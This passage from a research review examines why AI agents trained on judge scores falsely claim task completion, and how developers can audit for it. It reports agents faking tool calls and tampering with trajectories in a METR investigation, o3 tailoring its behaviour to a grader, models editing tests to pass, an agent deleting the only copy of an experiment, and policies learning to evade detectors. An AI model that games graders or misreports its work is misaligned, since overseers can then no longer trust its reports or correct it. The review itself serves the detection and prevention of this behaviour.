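Some evidence from scored tests suggests that agents are responding to the grader rather than following a fixed habit. In the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, a late version of o3 changed its behaviour according to what it believed the grader wanted. Smyth and colleagues also cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test in 2026. Agents that expected the scorer to inspect their trajectories tried out ways to tamper with those trajectories. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

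The two accounts overlap, since Greenblatt also attributes most of the behaviour to a mixture of learned heuristics rather than one coherent goal. The same model could have fixed habits in everyday use and respond flexibly to a grader when it recognizes a test. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. Rewarding accurate reports on similar tasks should weaken a habit, but a model that infers what its grader rewards might look for whatever the new grader fails to check.

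Smyth and colleagues add an explanation that could hold even if the judges made no mistakes. If the training tasks were easy enough that the agent always did the work it reported, the scores would never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. An agent that had learned only to claim completion would behave correctly throughout training, then overclaim when it met a longer or more tedious task. This explanation predicts few false claims among the highly rated training episodes, whereas many would be expected if the agent had learned to overclaim by fooling graders.

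### Limited skill, lost context and imitation

The simplest alternative explanation is that an agent lacks the skill to recognize that its work is incomplete, as with the code that went to the wrong repository. If so, more capable models should make fewer false claims, and agents should fail to identify the gap when asked about it. In OverclaimBench, more capable models within the Claude and GPT families were about as likely as weaker ones to give a misleading report when they had left files unopened. Greenblatt's models usually admitted that work was unfinished when asked, which suggests that they could have reported it.

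Some failures still come from a lack of skill. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file with a faulty proof and asked it to approve the proof. When it did, it restated the faulty step correctly, apparently recalling the standard argument instead of checking the one in the file. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. An agent that makes this kind of error may believe its own report.

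An agent could also lose track of its work as an episode gets longer. If so, false claims should be more common in long episodes and often concern early steps, and agents should also sometimes fail to mention work they did. Greenblatt saw Opus 4.5 stop early and oversell its work mostly near the end of its 200,000-token context window. With Opus 4.6, which has a million-token window, this tended to happen at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens.

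Lost context is a poor explanation for some of the OverclaimBench results. The security audit's files total about 17,000 tokens, or 3.5% of the smallest context window among the commercial models. Yet in one episode Claude Fable 5 opened only 41 of the 100 files, reported that it had read the full source code, and missed all four planted defects. Training could have produced the timing that Greenblatt observed, if episodes that ran out of space scored badly and models learned to finish before that happened.

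Finally, agents may imitate the reports that people write. People usually write a completion report after finishing the work, so a model trained on human text could reproduce the confident form of such a report without checking that the work is done. If so, false claims should be common before reinforcement learning begins, and should not depend on what the model believes about its grader. The o3 results count against imitation as a complete explanation, because the influence of the grader's supposed preferences grew during reinforcement learning.

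Running OverclaimBench on versions of one model saved before, during and after reinforcement learning would help separate these explanations. If imitation is the main cause, the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports should already be high in the version saved before training. If rewards for apparent success are the main cause, that share should rise during training, and rise faster when the judge sees only the final report.

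## Finding the pattern in training data

Developers who train agents on a judge's scores can usually look for end-weighting in their own records, and the most useful records are stored episodes with their scores. Some developers also use the judge's verdicts to train a reward model, which predicts the score with less compute and can learn the judge's preference for polished endings. Others fine-tune a model to imitate high-scoring episodes, so a false success that the judge accepted becomes an example to copy.

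These records are of limited use if they contain only the agent's text. An auditor also needs the tool results, the state the agent left behind, the judge's exact input, and the judge's version. The version matters because scores can change even when the agent does not, as they did when Mohammadi ran a judge on newer software.

### Good work also ends well

A correlation between scores and polished endings does not show that the judge rewards polish. Suppose 800 of 1,000 episodes succeeded, and a perfect judge gave each success a 1 and each failure a 0. If 80% of the successful episodes and 40% of the failed ones have polished endings, then 640 of the 720 polished episodes succeeded, compared with 160 of the 280 plain ones. The polished episodes average 0.89 and the plain ones 0.57, although polish had no influence on the judge.

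An auditor should therefore compare episodes with the same outcome. In this example, all the failed episodes score 0 whether or not their endings are polished, so the difference disappears. The outcome has to come from an independent check, not the judge, and the check should cover the early steps too. If it covered only the flight date, a booking with a needless fee would count as equally good as one without it. Comparing attempts at the same task also helps, because a hard task can both lower the score and lengthen the final report.

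### Re-scoring episodes with different endings

Changing the ending and keeping everything else the same gives stronger evidence. The auditor takes episodes with a known early mistake, along with versions in which that step is correct. Each version gets a plain ending and a polished one that report the same facts, and the judge scores all four combinations. Suppose these are the average scores:

| | Plain ending | Polished ending | Gain from polish |
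|---|---|---|---|
| Clean early steps | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Early mistake | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Cost of the mistake | 0.05 | 0.02 | |

On average, polish raises the score by 0.115 and the mistake lowers it by 0.035, so polish has more than three times the effect. An episode with the mistake and a polished ending scores 0.08 more than a clean episode with a plain ending. Polish also hides part of the mistake, which lowers the score by 0.05 when the ending is plain but by only 0.02 when it is polished. The weighted-sum model cannot represent this interaction because it just adds the two effects.

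In GRPO training, the ratio between the effects matters more than their size, because shrinking all the differences to a tenth would leave the advantages unchanged.

Whether 0.035 is too small a penalty depends on the mistake. It might be about right for opening an unnecessary page, but it is too small for a needless charge of 90 euros. Before seeing the judge's scores, people who know the task should decide how much the mistake and the polish ought to count.

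The test also needs many episodes. If the mistake's effect varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.15, a test on 25 episodes has a standard error of 0.03, almost as large as the effect. With 225 episodes, the standard error falls to 0.01.

Removing the ending is quicker than rewriting it, but the result is harder to interpret. If the agent's last step looks up the new booking to confirm it, that step contains real evidence of success, and a fair judge should be less certain without it. Cutting only the final report avoids this problem, unless the report is what the user asked for. An auditor can also swap the endings of two recorded attempts at the same task. This keeps the text natural, but details such as departure times must match, or the contradiction may affect the judge's score.

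Advani's rewriting test measured the effect of a false claim as well as a confident tone, because it turned a message saying that a refund needed manual approval into a claim that the refund had gone through. Yang and colleagues propose keeping the agent's work the same and giving the judge an overstated report, an accurate one, and one that hedges about work the agent did. The score for the task should be the same for all three, while a separate score for the report should favour the accurate one. They include the hedged report because penalizing only false claims could teach agents to leave out real achievements.

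Cutting the opening shows how much the judge uses it. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, gave judges different portions of episodes in which an agent might have reported a task as complete without meeting its requirements. The table shows how well the judges recognized false reports, as AUROC averaged over agents built on three models:

| Judge | Final answer only | Last 30% of the trajectory | Full trajectory |
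|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The first 70% of the trajectory added nothing on average. Xu and colleagues suspect that the last part holds most of the relevant evidence and that the rest distracts the judge. If so, relying on the ending made sense in these tasks. Repeating the comparison on episodes with known early mistakes would show whether the judges also rely on the ending when earlier steps matter.

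All these tests also work on a reward model. A reward model trained on the judge's labels could reward polish more or less than the judge does, so its results need a separate table.

### Locating early mistakes in real episodes

Re-scoring requires episodes with known early mistakes. An auditor can insert the mistakes, as Mohammadi and Ghafouri did, but inserted mistakes may be easier to notice than an agent's own. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected natural mistakes from 2,518 episodes of software repair, terminal work and biological data analysis. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each episode. They counted a step as a mistake only if it committed the agent to something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from a solution.

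The last steps rarely revealed the failure. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal episodes, the final step looked correct when considered alone.

Mistakes also tended to lead to more mistakes. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software repair and 5.3% in terminal work. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. A judge that detects only late errors may therefore still give a low score to an episode that went wrong early, and the shared advantage would penalize the early mistake too. Mistakes that cause no visible trouble later, like the misread fare rule, are the most likely to go unpenalized.

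Language-model judges are not yet a good substitute for the human annotators. Rahman and colleagues asked six large models to identify the first mistake in failed episodes. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in software repair, finding the mistake in 26.8% of episodes, and GPT-5.5 did best in terminal work, with 32.3%. The models often came close. In software repair, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of episodes and came within three steps of it in 48.7%.

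When asked only whether an episode contained a mistake, the models made different kinds of errors. In software repair, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty episodes, but about two in five of its warnings were false. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the faulty episodes.

A small model can learn to do better. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, which has 4 billion parameters, to label every step as correct or wrong, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the large models. For episodes with mistakes, the main part of its training reward was

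(share of correct steps labelled correct) × (share of wrong steps labelled wrong)

A model that labelled every step as correct would find no mistakes and get 0 with the product, whereas an average would give it 0.5. Scout also earned a smaller reward for the right verdict on the whole episode, so it had something to learn from before it could locate any mistakes.

The search should include successful episodes. In one episode that counted as solved, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions across their episodes, and a keyword search missed 77% of them.

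### Following the policy across checkpoints

Re-scoring shows what the judge rewards but not whether the policy has responded. To find out, an auditor can run checkpoints, which are versions of the policy saved during training, on a fixed set of tasks and score them all with the same version of the judge. Several measures are worth tracking:

| Measure | Warning sign | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
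| Length of the final report | Reports get longer while checked success stays flat | The judge's criteria ask for more detail |
| Share of episodes that claim completion | Claims rise faster than checked success | The check rejects good work in an unexpected form |
| Completion claims without a supporting action | The share rises | The agent performed the action in a way the search missed |
| Judged success minus checked success | The gap widens | The agent attempts harder parts of the task that the check misjudges |
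| Change from the starting model at each step | The change is concentrated in the final report | The agent learned a new format or when to stop |

Some of these take little computation. A phrase search like the one Advani used to sort closing messages can count completion claims. To find unsupported ones, a program can look for the action that each claim requires. A report of a refund, for example, needs a successful call to the refund tool.

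The most direct measure is the gap between the success rate according to the judge and the success rate when the results are checked, because it shows whether the judge's approval still matches real results. Where no program can check the results, people can check a sample. If their verdicts differ from the judge's on 40 of 200 episodes, the standard error of the gap is about 3 percentage points.

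Wang and colleagues used two measures to date the onset of exploitation in CHERRL, their test environment with a deliberately biased judge. The first was the average difference between the full reward and the quality score, and the second was the share of top-scoring answers that contained the rewarded feature. They smoothed both curves over five steps and found the first step at which both exceeded their thresholds. They did this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result as the onset. For self-praise on the instruction tasks, the 12 results fell between steps 478 and 492. For the rigid three-part format, they ranged from 301 to 443 because that habit developed gradually.

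Outside a test environment, developers rarely know the bias in advance or have a separate quality score. Wang and colleagues therefore also built a language-model agent that receives only the prompts, answers, criteria and total scores from the training log. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what changed, writes programs to count the suspected habit, and narrows down when it began. They tested it on the six runs with exploitation:

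| Detector | Average error in dating the onset | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent built on Qwen3.5-plus | 20 steps | 0 of 6 |
| Log-reading agent built on Qwen3.5-397B | 28 steps | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent, with Qwen3.5-plus | 33 steps | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with one of three Claude models | 45 to 70 steps | 0 of 6 |
| Fixed monitor without scores | 72 steps | 3 of 6 |
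| Fixed monitor with scores | 100 steps | 3 of 6 |

The two fixed monitors examined three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and could not choose others. Both missed the self-praise on health questions. A single closing comment that an answer meets the user's needs looks harmless, and the habit becomes visible only when a detector compares many answers over time. All six runs contained exploitation, so the results do not measure how often the log-reading agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it.

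### Where in an episode the policy has changed

To locate the changes that training made, an auditor can give the same stored text to the trained policy and its starting model, then compare their predictions at every position. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens v, and p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the trained policy and the starting model give to v. The divergence is zero where the two agree and grows as they differ.

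Measurements show that a rise near the end can be normal. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), researchers at Alibaba applied a related measure to models that had learned mathematics from program-checked rewards. More than 83% of positions barely changed under one training method, and more than 98% under another. The average change was largest at the start of an answer, fell in the middle, and rose slightly towards the end. The researchers link this pattern to the format of the answer and the decision to stop. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) also found the largest change near the start, followed by a sharp fall.

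An auditor therefore needs a baseline, ideally a second policy trained on the same tasks with checked outcomes. If end-weighting is present, the final report should change more in the policy trained on the judge's scores. It would also help to examine parts of the report separately. *Features as Rewards* (2026) compares divergence on statements that a check supported with divergence on statements it did not. The same method could show whether a policy has changed most in its unsupported completion claims.

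Changes in individual steps can be too small to notice. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the single actions of a trained terminal agent usually remained plausible under its starting model. The paper therefore also compares the probabilities of whole trajectories, which amounts to adding up

log π_trained(aₜ | hₜ) − log π_start(aₜ | hₜ)

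over all the steps. If this difference averages only 0.1 per step, the trained policy is about 150 times as likely as the starting model to take the same actions throughout a 50-step episode.

A large divergence late in an episode is not a sign of failure either. *TurnOPD* (2026) studied agents that learn by imitating a stronger model and measured how much each agent still diverged from that model. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, successful episodes often diverged more than failed ones, especially in late turns. In a search task, failed episodes diverged more, but mostly in early turns.

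Swapping text between the trained and starting models can show what a learned change does. In *Sparse but Critical*, inserting a small number of the trained model's tokens into the starting model's answers was enough to recover the gains from training. For agents, the starting model could write the final report on work the trained policy has already done. The booking or files would stay the same, so checked success could not change. If the judge's scores fell most of the way back to where they were before training, the policy's gains would have come mainly from learning to write better reports. An auditor would still have to read the reports, because the trained policy may have learned to describe its work more accurately.

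### Checking individual episodes

Once auditors see signs of a problem, they need to find the affected episodes. Advani trained simple text classifiers, which count words and pairs of neighbouring words, to distinguish false successes from real ones. Reviewing the 10% of episodes that a classifier ranked as most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the classifier's flags were correct.

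These figures probably overstate how well the classifier would do on new tasks. The rates that Advani reports for different numbers of flags imply an AUROC of about 0.91, but the classifier reached only 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. The accuracy of the judge's and the classifier's flags is also hard to compare, because nearly half the episodes in the judge's test were false successes, compared with about 7% in the classifier's test. The judge's flags were correct 58% of the time, but at the lower rate of false successes only about a tenth would be correct.

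The classifiers depend on the vocabulary of the domain they were trained on. When Advani trained them on airline episodes and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's AUROC to 0.83. Confident wording can also make the classifiers misclassify episodes, as it did in Advani's rewritten closing messages.

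Actions may be a more robust basis than wording for detecting false successes, because an agent would have to change what it does, not only what it writes, to evade detection. In AppWorld, a classifier given only the sequence of app calls separated false successes from honest failures with an AUROC of 0.95. False successes tended to contain many calls that read information and few that changed anything, whereas agents that admitted failure had often tried to make the same change several times. This test does not show how well the classifier separates false successes from real ones.

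Yang and colleagues check reports claim by claim. Their FaithDetector, built on GPT-6 Astra, splits a report into checkable claims and compares each one with the conversation and tool records up to that point. On 2,356 claims from coding agents' reports, it compared as follows with the same model when asked simply to find unfaithful claims:

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87% | 60% |
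| Flags that were correct | 91% | 79% |

In one report, an agent described a list as having infinite scroll, but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this discrepancy, which the simple request missed. But FaithDetector can be too strict. When an agent claimed that installing a package had created a certain file, FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked for the file, even though the installation normally creates it.

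Checking a report's claims cannot reveal everything the report leaves out, such as the unopened files that many OverclaimBench reports did not mention. To find those omissions, a detector would have to start from the user's request and list what the agent should have done.

### Reading the model's internal activations

Xu and colleagues try to detect a false report before the agent writes it. Their method, MCAIR, records activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) from one layer of the model just before the agent writes each step. It joins the first step's activations, a weighted average of the activations from the two or three steps before the last, and the last step's activations. A linear probe, a simple classifier, then uses a weighted sum of these numbers to estimate the risk that the final report will overstate what the agent achieved.

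The researchers tested the probe on 3,210 episodes from agents built on three open models, of which 940 ended in a false report of completion. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best judge on each model. Leaving out the first step lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05. Episodes that later ended in a false report already had a higher average risk while the agent was still working, and for Qwen3-8B this was true from early on.

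These figures may overstate how well the probe detects false reports. In every episode with a false report, the task was impossible to complete as requested, while the other episodes included both completed tasks and honest reports of failure. The probe may therefore have partly learned to distinguish impossible tasks from possible ones. Testing it only on failed episodes would show how well it separates false reports from honest ones.

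MCAIR can also intervene during an episode. When the estimated risk exceeds 50%, the software asks the agent to review its evidence, and it asks again before the agent delivers its report. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a false report under different instructions:

| Instruction to the agent | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 12B with MCAIR | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B with MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
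| Finish the task and do not give up easily | 57.9% | 18.4% | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Report any limitations honestly | 37.7% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 9.8% |

Correcting episodes leaves fewer false reports in the training data for models to imitate. An auditor can also apply a probe to old episodes by running the stored text through the model again, but this requires access to the checkpoint that produced them. Developers who use another company's model usually lack that access.

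### Rare faults and training against a detector

When faults are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Advani's figures imply that the text classifier flagged 72% of the false successes and about 5% of the real ones. In telecom, only 0.4% of episodes were false successes, so if the classifier performed equally well there, about 19 of every 20 flags would be wrong. Reviewers can still use it to choose which episodes to read, but automatically deleting or penalizing everything it flags would mostly affect real successes.

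Combining detectors helps if they make different errors. Advani's classifier and the best judge caught partly different sets of false successes, and a weighted average of their scores raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that reducing the reward whenever a detector flags an episode can teach a model to evade the detector (*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*). They also found that a detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work during training. Developers should therefore leave at least one detector and a sample of independently checked episodes out of the reward calculation. If the detector used in the reward flags fewer false claims but the checked sample contains as many as before, the policy has probably learned to avoid detection.

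### Contaminated fine-tuning data

Episodes that pass a flawed judge can do further harm when developers reuse them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with arithmetic puzzles in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file and can edit a second file that tests the solution, so it can pass either by solving the puzzle or by changing the test.

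Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept those that passed the test. About 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining solutions had passed by cheating, and the filter could not remove them because it relied on the same test. The researchers then fine-tuned other models on these solutions and trained them further with reinforcement learning, using the test result as the main reward.

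Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models almost never cheated at first, so a check right after fine-tuning would have found almost nothing. But several began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B eventually cheated on more than 96% of the puzzles.

The effect varied between models. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat, and some smaller models cheated on fewer than 20% of puzzles. For three of the small models, Khalifa and colleagues raised the share of cheating examples to 5, 10 or 20% while keeping the total at 2,000 examples. With 10 or 20%, the models began to cheat sooner than with 5%, and two of the three also ended up cheating more often.

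False reports by agents could pass through a judge's filter in the same way. Advani's airline and retail episodes included about 4,500 real successes and 600 false ones. If a judge accepted all the real successes, 70% of the false ones and nothing else, false successes would make up about 8.5% of the accepted episodes, seven times the share in the puzzle experiment. Nobody has tested whether fine-tuning on such episodes would make overclaiming return during later reinforcement learning. A false claim about a refund also differs from editing a test, so the same percentage may not have the same effect.

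Raising the score required for reuse might not help, because a false success with a polished ending can score higher than an honestly reported episode with a plain ending. Developers need evidence that the original judge did not use, such as the final state of a database or a comparison of each claim with the recorded actions. If an episode contains good work but a false report, they can correct the report and keep the rest.
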